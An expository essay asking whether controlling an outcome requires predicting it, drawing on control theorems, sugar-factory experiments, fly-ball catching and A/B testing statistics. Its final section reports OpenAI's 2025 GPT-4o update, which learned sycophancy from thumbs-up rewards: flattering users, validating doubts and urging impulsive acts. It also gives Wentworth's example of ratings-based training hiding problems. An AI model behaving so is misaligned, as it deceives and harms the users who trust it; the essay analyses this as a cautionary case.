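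Suppose that performance is 100 − (u − 6)², so the best setting is 6, but the controller does not have this formula. It starts at u = 2, tries 1.5 and 2.5, and measures 79.75 and 87.75. The higher setting did better by 8, so the controller moves up by a quarter of that, to 4. There it tries 3.5 and 4.5, finds a difference of 4, and moves up to 5. The next move takes it to 5.5. Its distance from the peak halves each time, just as the error in the heated room did. If the peak had been below the starting point, the same procedure would have moved the controller down.

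*An Extremum-Seeking Co-Simulation Based Framework for Passivation Theory* (2016) traces extremum seeking to a 1922 paper by Leblanc and mentions anti-lock brakes among its uses. Tyres grip best at a certain degree of slip, which depends on the road surface, so a braking system that searches for the best grip can work on roads its designers never measured. According to *Extremum Seeking Control* (2026), the literature includes well over twenty thousand publications, partly because the method can solve such problems while a system is running and without an accurate model of it.

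The controller cannot predict whether a higher or a lower setting will do better, and half of its trial moves on a slope make things worse. It still finds the peak reliably if the differences in results are large enough to stand out from random variation and the peak does not move faster than the search. An A/B test used to decide whether to keep a change is a similar feedback loop. However, the controller climbs whatever slope it starts on, so small trial moves will not reveal a higher peak across a valley.

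### What the model theorems prove

Extremum seeking works without an accurate model, but several well-known theorems seem to imply that good control requires one. If a model is a prediction, these theorems would support the claim that controlling an outcome requires being able to predict it. Whether they do depends on each theorem's assumptions and its definition of a model.

In Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem", a regulator's action R and the state S of the rest of the system together determine an outcome Z. Each state occurs with a fixed probability, and regulation is successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this always does the same thing in the same state. Suppose a regulator sometimes produced outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state. It could lower the entropy of Z by always producing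 whichever of the two is already more common overall, so it was not the best regulator. If two actions in a state lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random adds needless complexity.

The "model" is just the mapping from S to R. In the heated room, u = 20 − d once the error has gone, so anyone who sees that the heater is adding 8 degrees can work out that the room would otherwise be at 12. In this sense the heater's setting is a model of the unheated temperature, but it contains no forecast, and error correction brought it to that value.

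The mapping can also be trivial. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball goes into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is then an ideal regulator. The angle is a function of the hole's location, because a constant counts as a function, but no one would call it a model of that location. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit. By this standard the thermostat regulates the room very well, because the temperature hardly varies.

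John Wentworth adds, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, that the regulator in the original proof observes the system's state directly, so even a regulator that just copies the state counts as a model of it. His version reaches a stronger conclusion by changing the problem. The regulator receives some information now and more later. It keeps only as much of the early information as it needs, and the later information determines which of many tasks it faces. To do as well as possible at all of them, it has to keep something equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's states. This is a real model, but the regulator needs it because its task is not settled until later, whereas a thermostat has only one task.

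The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, concerns disturbances that change over time. Suppose that d falls by one degree at every step, as it might on a winter evening. With k = 0.5, the room no longer reaches 20 degrees but settles at 18, where each correction adds one degree and the cold removes one. To close the gap, the controller needs a second quantity, v, which it adds to u at every step and increases slightly whenever the room is too cold. With suitable adjustments, v settles at exactly 1 and the error is zero. The controller then keeps raising the heat by one degree per step, matching the fall in d, without any correction from the thermometer.

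Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a general version of the principle, which rests on four assumptions:

1. An environment disturbs the process that the controller regulates, and nothing affects the environment in return.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller runs without input from the process.
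4. Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

It follows that the controller is a simplified copy of the environment. Some mapping takes each state of the environment to a state of the controller, and it remains correct as both change. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate. They call the third quite strong, since many controllers violate it, including any that must keep reacting to random disturbances to stay within a margin of error. Without the fourth assumption, the controller models the whole system, including itself. They also point out that the mapping exists outside the system, in a designer's or theorist's description of it.

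Thobani argues that this notion of a model is still too broad. As a bicycle rolls over uneven ground, the spring in its suspension lengthens and shortens with the height of the ground, and on suitable terrain it meets the formal criteria for a model. But nobody could use the spring to predict the ground ahead, because it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it. Thobani suggests that a real model has to make predictions that an agent can use.

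By that test, v comes closer to being a forecast than the spring does. If the thermometer failed, the controller would go on adding a degree per step, much like someone who expected the evening to keep getting colder. So when a disturbance follows a pattern, removing the error completely can require something that works like a forecast of that pattern. But the controller without v still kept the room within two degrees of the target. Here a forecast improves control that is already fairly good without it.

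Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can always interpret any successful controller as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on new evidence as a reasoner should. The theorem assumes only that time passes in steps, that nothing is random, and that there is at least one starting point from which the controller and its environment remain in good states forever.

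Virgo and colleagues test this with a doorstop. It has only one state, so the observer must attribute to it a single, unchanging belief, roughly that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. They accept that this model is trivial and may not be worth taking seriously. For a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, the interpretation would match what she really knows. But they insist that the observer chooses the interpretation in both cases, so the theorem cannot establish that an agent that controls something has its own beliefs about it.

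### Agents with many goals

A more recent theorem does produce predictions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of sub-goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and is governed by fixed probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and can see the current state. They also assume that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

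From the behaviour of such an agent, an observer can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state. The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is one half, n is 101, and the agent does only half as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), the observer's estimate will be within 0.1 of the true value. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

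The observer gets these numbers by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot might have a lever that sometimes opens a door. The observer asks it to choose, before it starts, between making the door open at most five times in ten pulls and making it open more than five times. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. By changing the number five and asking again, the observer can estimate how often the lever works. Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption that the agent is competent, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

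"Model" here means a set of step predictions, which estimate the probability that each action will have each result. The theorem therefore seems to support the foresight requirement, but Richens and colleagues also prove that its conclusion fails for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent only has to choose the best action, and its choice does not reveal how likely that action is to work. The thermostat is not a counterexample to their main theorem, because it has a single goal and the theorem concerns agents with a great many.

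*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that an agent that does well at goals involving a particular action or result must have an accurate estimate for it, even if the agent's other estimates are wrong. This fits ordinary skill quite well, since a good car driver may have no idea how a lorry would handle.

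An observer with well-chosen questions can extract these predictions from the agent's behaviour, but the agent may never have made them. Richens and colleagues say that they have proved that a model is encoded in that behaviour. They do not claim that the agent uses the model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The agent may be like Dan, the sprinter whose coach could predict his success when he could not.

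A defender can reply that, under the weaker form of the requirement, the agent only has to be *able* to predict. Someone with enough goals within reach could ask herself the observer's questions, such as which bet on the lever she would take, and learn from her answers how often she expects it to work. This is a good reply for versatile agents, and it suggests that anyone with very broad control over her surroundings could make many step predictions. It doesn't support the requirement for an agent who can reliably do only one thing. It also doesn't imply that the predictions have to come first, since a versatile agent may have acquired both the skill and the information by trying things and seeing what happened.

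### People who control what they cannot explain

Psychologists have looked for the same gap between control and prediction in people. In the best-known experiments, which Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, reported, participants managed a simulated sugar factory. They chose the number of workers at each step and tried to bring output to a target, such as 9,000 tons, and keep it there. The computer calculated the output with a formula that they never saw:

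new output = 2 × workers − last output + a random −1, 0 or 1

with output in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds. The formula makes the factory surprisingly hard to manage. Suppose it has 600 workers and produces 6,000 tons. A manager who wants 9,000 might hire 300 more people. Leaving out the random part, output jumps to 12,000 tons. If she then keeps the workforce at 900, it falls back to 6,000, and it will go on alternating between the two until she does something else.

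In three experiments, Berry and Broadbent compared how well people controlled such systems with how well they answered written questions about them afterwards. Practice made people significantly better at controlling the system but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. In a summary of later work, Dienes and Berry (1997) similarly report that people can learn to reach a target and stay there without being able to tell others how to make the decisions.

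This is striking evidence that people can control a system without being able to predict it only if the questions measured everything the participants knew, and they may not have. A manager who reaches the target quickly and stays near it sees only a few combinations of workforce and output, while a bad manager sees many. The bad manager may therefore do better on a questionnaire about the factory in general, even if the good one knows all she needs to about the situations she keeps meeting. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) also discusses how hard it is to establish whether such knowledge is explicit.

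The good manager may remember what worked. *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* (Holt and Osman, 2017) reviews, among other theories, models of instance-based learning, in which people store situations together with what they did and how it turned out. A manager might recall that the last time output stood at 8,000 tons, hiring 900 workers brought it close to the target. She could act on that memory without knowing the formula. But the memory does seem to let her predict the next step in a familiar situation, even if she would be lost in an unfamiliar one.

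Other experiments suggest that people learn more than a stock of examples. *Prediction, Explanation, and Control* cites work by Hagmayer and colleagues, who found that people learned about causes spontaneously while controlling a changing system. This counts against the common assumption that control relies mainly on procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of what to do rather than of how things work. However, *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* reports a finding by Vollmeyer and colleagues that people with a narrow goal in a new environment learn less about its overall structure and are less likely to use systematic methods, such as varying one thing at a time.

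The sugar factory experiments are good evidence that people can control a system without a *general* ability to predict or explain it. They are weaker evidence that people can do so without any step predictions, because few of the experiments rule out expectations about specific situations a person has already met.

In 2012 Magda Osman and Maarten Speekenbrink compared two ways of learning about a system to see which skills each taught. Some participants learned by intervening to bring an outcome to a target, and others by predicting the outcome from what they observed. According to *Dynamics of decision-making*, those who had learned by controlling could transfer their knowledge to tests of prediction, but those who had learned by predicting could not transfer theirs to tests of control.

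If this is right, people can learn to predict a system as a by-product of learning to control it, roughly as the theorem of Richens and colleagues would suggest, but practice in forecasting does not by itself give them control. One likely reason is that someone who only watches a system cannot easily distinguish what causes the outcome from what merely accompanies it, as with the error messages in Office 365. However, part of the difference may have arisen because people who had only made predictions had no practice at intervening, and it might shrink once they had a little.

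### Running to catch a ball

Participants in such experiments have plenty of time to decide, but a baseball fielder has only a few seconds to reach a ball that may land far from him. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the traditional explanation that he sees how the ball leaves the bat, simulates its flight in his mind, predicts where it will land, and runs there.

A fielder can catch a fly ball by feedback, using the angle at which he looks up at it. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is no air resistance, that gravity is 10 metres per second squared, and that the ball will land 80 metres from the batter after four seconds. The table gives the tangent of that angle, which is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, for fielders standing still at three different distances from the batter.

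| Time | Fielder at 70 m | Fielder at 80 m | Fielder at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 seconds | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For a fielder in the right place, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation grows at a constant rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball is going over his head and he should run back. If its growth slows down, the ball will drop in front of him and he should run in. A fielder who keeps adjusting his speed so that the growth stays steady will arrive where the ball comes down without working out where that is. Psychologists call this optical acceleration cancellation. Like the controller in the heated room, he only has to see an error and know which way to move to reduce it.

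In another feedback theory, the fielder runs so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line. When the ball flies normally, a fielder following any of these theories would catch it and run a fairly similar path, so watching ordinary games does little to distinguish them. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) therefore tested the theories in virtual reality, where they could change a ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players' running fitted optical acceleration cancellation, but not the straight-line theory or the theory that fielders predict the landing point and run to it.

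The test makes it hard to believe that fielders work out a landing point early and then rely on it, but it does not exclude every role for prediction. A fielder could start with a rough forecast and let feedback take over when the ball behaves oddly, as it did much more often in the laboratory than it would on a field. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* reports the opposing view of Chodosh and colleagues that real fielders, such as Willie Mays, look at the ball, predict where it will come down, run there at full speed and wait for it.

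*The predictive outfielder* objects that the feedback strategies do not account for how people predict later parts of the ball's flight, which it regards as essential for coping with delays in planning movements. Nerves and muscles do take time to respond, and late feedback can disrupt control, as in the heated room. But a controller can tolerate some delay if its corrections are moderate, as the same example shows, and a lag of a fraction of a second is short compared with a flight of several seconds. Delay is a stronger argument for prediction in the last moments of a catch, when the hand has to close at the right instant.

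Feedback also does not explain how fielders decide whether they can catch a ball, which they have to do before they run or soon after they start. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) tested whether people use optical acceleration cancellation to judge if a ball is catchable, given how fast they can run and accelerate. They concluded that these judgments are not based on it. A fielder can reach the ball by correcting his speed as he runs, but to shout to a teammate that he will take it, he needs some idea beforehand of whether he can.

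## Engineers who improve algorithms by testing changes

Engineers who tune a feed with A/B tests rely on feedback, as the fielder does, but each correction takes them weeks. At a large online service, they test a change on randomly chosen users for a week or two, launch or discard it, and move on to the next idea.

Large companies test a great many changes. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that 58 teams at the music service ran 520 experiments on the mobile app's home screen in one year.

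No company can debate each of so many results at length, so most adopt a standard procedure for using a test's result to choose which version to launch. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) call this a decision rule in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. The simplest rule is to launch whichever version did best. Many companies also require statistical significance, which means that a difference as large as the one measured would rarely arise by chance if the change had no effect. They may add guardrails, which are metrics such as app crashes or customer complaints that must not get worse. Spotify's teams launch a change if it improves a key metric and worsens none. If a metric gets worse, they stop and rework the idea.

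The tests have to be large because the effects are small. Kohavi, Linowski and their co-authors, who have reviewed thousands of experiments, say that a change typically moves a metric by less than one per cent. They give a common rule for the number of users needed in each version:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect the engineers want to detect, and σ² is the variance of the metric, a measure of how much the metric differs between users. With the usual threshold for significance, this number of users gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. Suppose 5 per cent of visitors to a site buy something, and the engineers want to detect a rise to 5.025 per cent, a relative gain of 0.5 per cent. Then σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, δ is 0.00025, and each version needs about 12 million users.

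### How often a change helps

Most of the changes that engineers test don't help. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of the share of tested ideas that companies believe were real improvements: 33 per cent at Microsoft, 15 per cent at its search engine Bing, 10 per cent at Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads, and 8 per cent for search at the rental site Airbnb. The figures are rough because companies count successes in different ways.

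More recent numbers from Spotify are similar. Rydberg (2026), in *The Real ROI of Experimentation*, reports that about 12 per cent of experiments were winners. In another 42 per cent, the team decided not to launch after guardrails detected a problem. Spotify explains that its engineers have already spent years improving the product, so making it better takes a great idea and flawless execution, while a single bug can make it worse. Roughly a third of its experiments gave no usable answer, for reasons such as faulty set-up or too few users.

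### Forecasting the result of a test

The low success rate matters more because engineers cannot always pick out the good ideas beforehand. At Bing, an idea for displaying the headlines of advertisements went untested for six months because nobody thought it important. When an engineer tested it, according to Rydberg, revenue rose by 12 per cent, worth more than 100 million dollars a year in the United States alone.

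People who guess at the results of finished tests do a little better than chance at best. GoodUI's *Beyond Opinions About Opinions* analysed 70,149 guesses about which of two versions had won, and about 59 per cent were right. Accuracy on individual tests ranged from about 13 to 94 per cent. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, mentions a contest in which more than 200 professionals averaged 2.3 right answers out of 8. If each question had three possible answers (better, worse or no clear difference), random guessing would have averaged about 2.7.

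Dooskin's study measured agreement among 15 experts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with one another fairly well (0.53), but their predictions matched the real results no better than chance. They seem to have shared ideas about what works that didn't help them predict the results.

Experience does help people predict that a change will have little effect. In 2023 three researchers reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons had raised the click rate by 55 per cent, in a test with 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and their colleagues asked 87 people with experience of A/B tests what they expected from such a change, and the median answer was 0.1 per cent. Three new tests, with about seven million users in total, then gave estimates of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none of them statistically significant.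 The practitioners were right to expect a tiny effect, but someone who expects almost nothing from every change still can't say which of a hundred will be the exception. However, Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer, in *A/B Testing Throwdown*, think that people with enough experience can predict the outcomes of some kinds of change.

AI models were no better than people until recently. In Dooskin's study, from June 2026, the model Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of both versions in 330 real tests and picked the winner. Its kappa was 0.14. On the tests with statistically significant results it was 0.11, which could easily have been chance, and a more expensive model did no better. (Dooskin uses kappa because companies like to publish their successes. In this collection, anyone who always picked the new version would have been right about three times in four.)

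By November, a newer model called UX-1 was forecasting much better. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) reports that UX-1 correctly classified 267 of 318 past website tests as a win for the old page, a win for the new one or inconclusive. Always picking the new page would have been right 137 times. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.75. UX-1 predicted a win for 126 new pages, of which 118 had won, and failed to predict 19 other wins for new pages.

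So line 2 of the argument against the engineers, that they cannot predict what each change will do, is doubtful for web pages. It is more plausible for ranking algorithms, where a new weight changes which posts every user sees. Some companies hope to test changes on language models instead of users. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, consider it unrealistic to expect models to respond just as people do. They propose calibrating the models' responses against those of people, which still requires data from real users.

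### A hundred changes

Suppose a team has 100 ideas for changes to test in a year and doesn't know which are good. Of these changes, 15 would raise the metric by 0.5 per cent, 15 would lower it by 0.5 per cent and 70 would have no effect. Their effects add up. The team's tests have 80 per cent power to detect a rise of 0.5 per cent, and a change with no effect has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing.

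| True effect | Changes | Chance of passing | Expected launches | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5% | 15 | 80% | 12 | +6% |
| None | 70 | 2.5% | 1.75 | 0 |
| −0.5% | 15 | About 1 in a million | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The team launches about 14 changes, of which 12 are good and 2 are useless, and the metric rises by about 6 per cent. If it launched all 100 without testing them, the good and bad changes would cancel out. If it launched 14 at random, the metric would rise less than half the time. The ideas are the same in each case, so the whole gain comes from finding out which ones to keep.

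Testing on many users provides nearly all the protection against harm. A harmful change passes only if random error makes it look good by a wide margin, which almost never happens with this many users.

A real programme at Airbnb had similar results. Kohavi, Linowski and their colleagues report that 250 experiments on search over a year and a half together raised the share of visitors who booked by 6 per cent, and that the average successful experiment added 0.3 per cent. If 8 per cent of the experiments succeeded, as the earlier figure for Airbnb search suggests, 20 successes of 0.3 per cent each would add up to the 6 per cent total.

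### Why measured gains are too high

A team that adds up the measured effects of the changes it launched will usually overestimate their total effect. Each measurement includes some random error, and the team is more likely to launch a change when the error makes it look better. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

In the example, the typical random error in a measured effect (its standard error) is about 0.18 percentage points, and a change passes if it appears to add at least 0.35 per cent. The good changes really add 0.5 per cent. Some have bad luck in the test and fail, and those that pass appear to add 0.56 per cent on average. The useless changes that pass appear to add 0.42 per cent. The team's total is therefore

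12 × 0.56 + 1.75 × 0.42 ≈ 7.5 per cent

although the true rise is 6 per cent. About half of the excess comes from good changes that look better than they are, and the other half from changes that do nothing.

The general formula for the overstatement that one test adds to the total, on average, is

s × φ(c − a/s)

where s is the standard error, a is the true effect, c is the pass mark in standard errors (here 1.96) and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A change that is certain to pass or certain to fail adds almost nothing to the bias. The bias comes mostly from changes near the pass mark, where a little luck decides the result.

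*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) studied the problem at Airbnb, where teams launched the changes that had significant positive results. According to *MUSE* (2025), the study examined how adding up the results of only the significant experiments can overstate the total effect, and proposed estimators that adjust for this.

Chou and colleagues point out that the bias shrinks as the number of users per test grows, but that running more tests of the same size only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Their remedy is to split the users in each test into two groups, choose the winner with one and measure its effect with the other. This works because the luck that helped a change win in the first group does not carry over to the second.

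They used this method to compare decision rules on 123 past tests at Netflix, and estimated that a new rule would have increased the total gain by 33 per cent. Netflix adopted it. With a better rule for choosing among the same ideas, the company could expect larger gains, even though no one had become better at forecasting what a single change would do.

### What the engineers do reliably

On the reliability account, whether the engineers control the outcome depends on the goal and on a suitable set of circumstances. Here the goal is to raise the metric over the year by launching changes, and the engineers' plan is to test every idea and keep what passes. Across the set of circumstances, chance varies which users see which version, while the size of the tests stays fixed. It is less obvious whether the ideas should vary too, so the table gives the team's success rate both when every year's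 batch has exactly the mix described above and when each idea separately has a 15 per cent chance of being good and the same chance of being harmful.

| Goal for the year | Same mix of ideas every year | Mix varies by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metric rises | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Rises by at least 5% | 94% | 77% |
| Rises by at least 6% | 65% | 55% |
| Rises by at least 7% | 17% | 31% |

Either way, the engineers have almost complete control over whether the metric rises, but much less over how far. They have very little control over whether any particular idea is good, but by testing each one they release four in five of the good ideas and block almost all of the harmful ones.

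Unlike Mike with his dice, the engineers could also bring about the opposite result. If they kept the changes that tested badly, the metric would fall by about 6 per cent.

The engineers' control depends on a supply of good ideas, unlike that of the woman at the lock, and Spotify treats a falling share of winners as a possible sign of diminishing returns. But the team can still control the direction of the metric when good ideas are quite scarce. If only 2 ideas in 100 were good, at least one would pass in 96 years out of 100, though the gain would be under 1 per cent. If no ideas were good, even perfect tests could not raise the metric.

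Following the cycle is not enough for control if the tests are bad. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a published test in which a new page supposedly raised sales or sign-ups by 337 per cent. Only 3 of 82 visitors to the old page bought or signed up, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one. The test would have needed more than 41,000 visitors to each page to detect even a 10 per cent improvement reliably. With so few, it had about a 3 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of that size. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that even if a third of such ideas were good, a statistically significant result would be a false alarm 63 per cent of the time.

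If a team tests our 100 changes with only about 80 users per version, an effect of 0.5 per cent in either direction is too small to detect, so good, bad and useless changes all have about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The team launches two or three of them, and the metric really rises in only about 23 years out of 100. In one of those years, the engineers intended to raise the metric, tested every change and got the rise they wanted, but they had no more control over it than the batter who shut his eyes had over his home run. They might even have launched one of the same good changes as the careful team.

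A team with about a sixth of the careful team's users per test has 20 per cent power instead of 80. It launches about three good changes and two useless ones, and the metric rises in about 96 years out of 100. But the winner's curse is now severe, and the measured gains add up to about 5.2 per cent when the true gain is 1.5 per cent. The team has a lot of control over whether the metric rises, but it greatly overestimates how much it has raised it. If it promised another 5 per cent next year based on its own measurements, it would almost certainly break the promise.

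### Whether the engineers know enough for Levy

Levy's condition is met if there is a basic action that the engineers know is highly likely to raise the metric. There are two places to look for such an action.

The first is the launch of a change that has passed its test. In the example, about 12 of every 14 changes that pass are good, so the engineer can be 87 per cent confident that launching this one will raise the metric. The figure would be lower if fewer of the ideas were good. Kohavi and colleagues used Airbnb search's success rate of 8 per cent, counted every other change as useless, and put the chance that a passing change is a false alarm at 26 per cent. If a chance of about three in four counts as "highly likely", the engineers meet the condition each time they launch a change, even though they could not have met it for the same change a month earlier.

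The other candidate is the programme as a whole. An engineer with a record like Airbnb's knows that a year of testing and keeping what passes is very likely to raise the metric. However, a year's work by dozens of people is hardly a basic action. A strict reader of Levy could conclude for that reason alone that the engineers don't control the rise, but by the same reasoning a bricklayer doesn't control whether his wall gets built, since no single movement will build it. If the condition is to cover anything that takes longer than a moment, it has to allow a planned series of actions, even if later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. On this reading of the condition, the experienced engineers control the rise.

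It may still exclude a first-year team that has the same skills and ideas but no record of its own and no knowledge of other teams' records. Like Ruth with her box, such a team has as much control as one that can predict its success, but it has no good reason to promise anyone a result. Few new teams know so little, since companies now publish their success rates.

The three-line argument against the engineers therefore fails for a team with a track record. If "what she does" in line 1 means the year's programme, the engineers meet the requirement, because they can predict that the programme will raise the metric. If it means a single change, line 1 implies that nobody controls a result without foreseeing each step towards it, and the search through the lock's combinations is a counterexample. The argument is persuasive only if we read line 1 as being about the whole programme and line 2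 as being about a single change.

Good forecasts of single changes would be useful. A company that owned the 318 web pages on which UX-1 made its forecasts could have launched the 126 that the model favoured without testing any of them, and it would have got 118 of the 137 winners at almost no cost. A company with no forecasts that tested all 318 would have found all 137. The first company could predict its steps much better than the second but would have ended up with fewer improvements, so it is hard to believe that it had more control over whether its pages improved.

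### Whether their control stops at the metric

A better reply for defenders of the foresight requirement is to grant that the engineers control the metric but deny that they control much else. Suppose the metric is time spent in the app, and it rose by 6 per cent. Users may be finding more posts they enjoy, scrolling further because the posts they want are harder to find, or staying to argue with strangers. The test result is consistent with all three explanations. Defenders can say that if the engineers don't know which change in users' behaviour produced the gain, they have controlled the metric but not what it was supposed to measure.

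Some evidence suggests that this ignorance is deep. Dooskin checked whether knowing how often a type of change had won elsewhere helped predict whether it would win in a new test. It hardly did, with a kappa of 0.015. If engineers understood why their past winners had worked, that knowledge should carry over to similar changes better than this. Rydberg believes that teams at Spotify come up with better ideas as they learn about users, but admits that the company cannot prove it.

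Many companies judge changes by a proxy, a quantity they can measure quickly, because the long-term outcome they want takes too long to appear. Chou and colleagues warn that a change can raise the proxy without improving that outcome, even when the two are strongly correlated.

The reply is right about how far the engineers' control extends. The reliability account implies the same limit, since a team that nearly always raises time spent may succeed only half the time, or less, at making people enjoy the app more. But the reply does not rescue line 1. If the engineers could predict exactly how every change would affect time spent, they would no longer need tests, and they still would not know whether users were enjoying the app. Perfect step predictions about the metric would therefore not extend their control any further.

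The team could extend its control by also asking a random sample of users in each group whether their time was well spent, and launching only the changes that improved the answers. This would give it some control over what users say about their time, without having to predict the effect of any single change. Netflix did something similar when it chose its decision rule by the effect on its long-term goal, which it could estimate only by combining many past tests. It is much harder for engineers to manage without understanding why a change works when no test measures the outcome that matters, or when that outcome arrives after they have made their decision.

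## Where trial and error fails without foresight

The engineers who tested a hundred changes could afford to guess badly. When they tried a harmful change, some users had a slightly worse feed for a week or two, the test revealed the harm, and the engineers switched the change off. Trial and error gives people control without step predictions when conditions are roughly as forgiving as that:

1. They measure the result they care about.
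2. They get the measurement before the change does serious harm.
3. They can undo the change.
4. The environment stays much the same from the test to later use.
5. They survive their errors and can try again.

The lock that jams after three errors violates the last condition, and the heating controller that gets its readings late violates the second. When a condition fails, sometimes a forecast can make up for it, usually one much less detailed than a prediction of everything the change will do.

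### Harm that no test measures

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked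 beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the model can answer a question honestly or flatteringly. The main signal scores the honest answer 2 points higher, and the other signals together score the flattering one 1 point higher, so training favours honesty by 1 point. If OpenAI then adds a signal that scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher, training favours flattery by half a point, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

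OpenAI tested the combined model before launching it. Offline evaluations, which used fixed test data on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the good test results, despite the expert testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

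The A/B tests were badly suited to catching this error. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in these tests, and the update had added the same ratings to the training. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, then training on their ratings produces more flattery, and testing on their ratings makes the flattery look like an improvement. A larger test would not have helped, because its ratings would have had the same bias.

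Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes an executive who rewards software developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training an AI model on human ratings works in much the same way, fixing some problems and making the remaining ones harder to see.

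To avoid the mistake, OpenAI needed to foresee that sycophancy might get worse and to measure it, but it did not need to predict what the update would do in any given conversation. People at the company had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not yet become part of the launch process.

In other cases nobody has thought of the risk. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as promised and he publishes the plans, but he never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Running the generator more times would not prompt him to ask. People who rely on tests therefore still have to guess which side effects to look for.

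Such a guess can be very vague, as the testers' was. OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to them, but that looks easier in hindsight, because the public rarely hears about testers whose doubts came to nothing. Suppose 5 updates in 100 have a serious problem, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Their unease would be justified only about one time in six. That makes it a poor forecast, but still a good reason to delay a launch for a week and find out what is bothering them.

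OpenAI changed its process in roughly this direction. It said it would add tests for sycophancy. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish the known limitations of each update. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

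### Feedback that arrives late

OpenAI learned about the problem quickly once the update was public. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the flattery.

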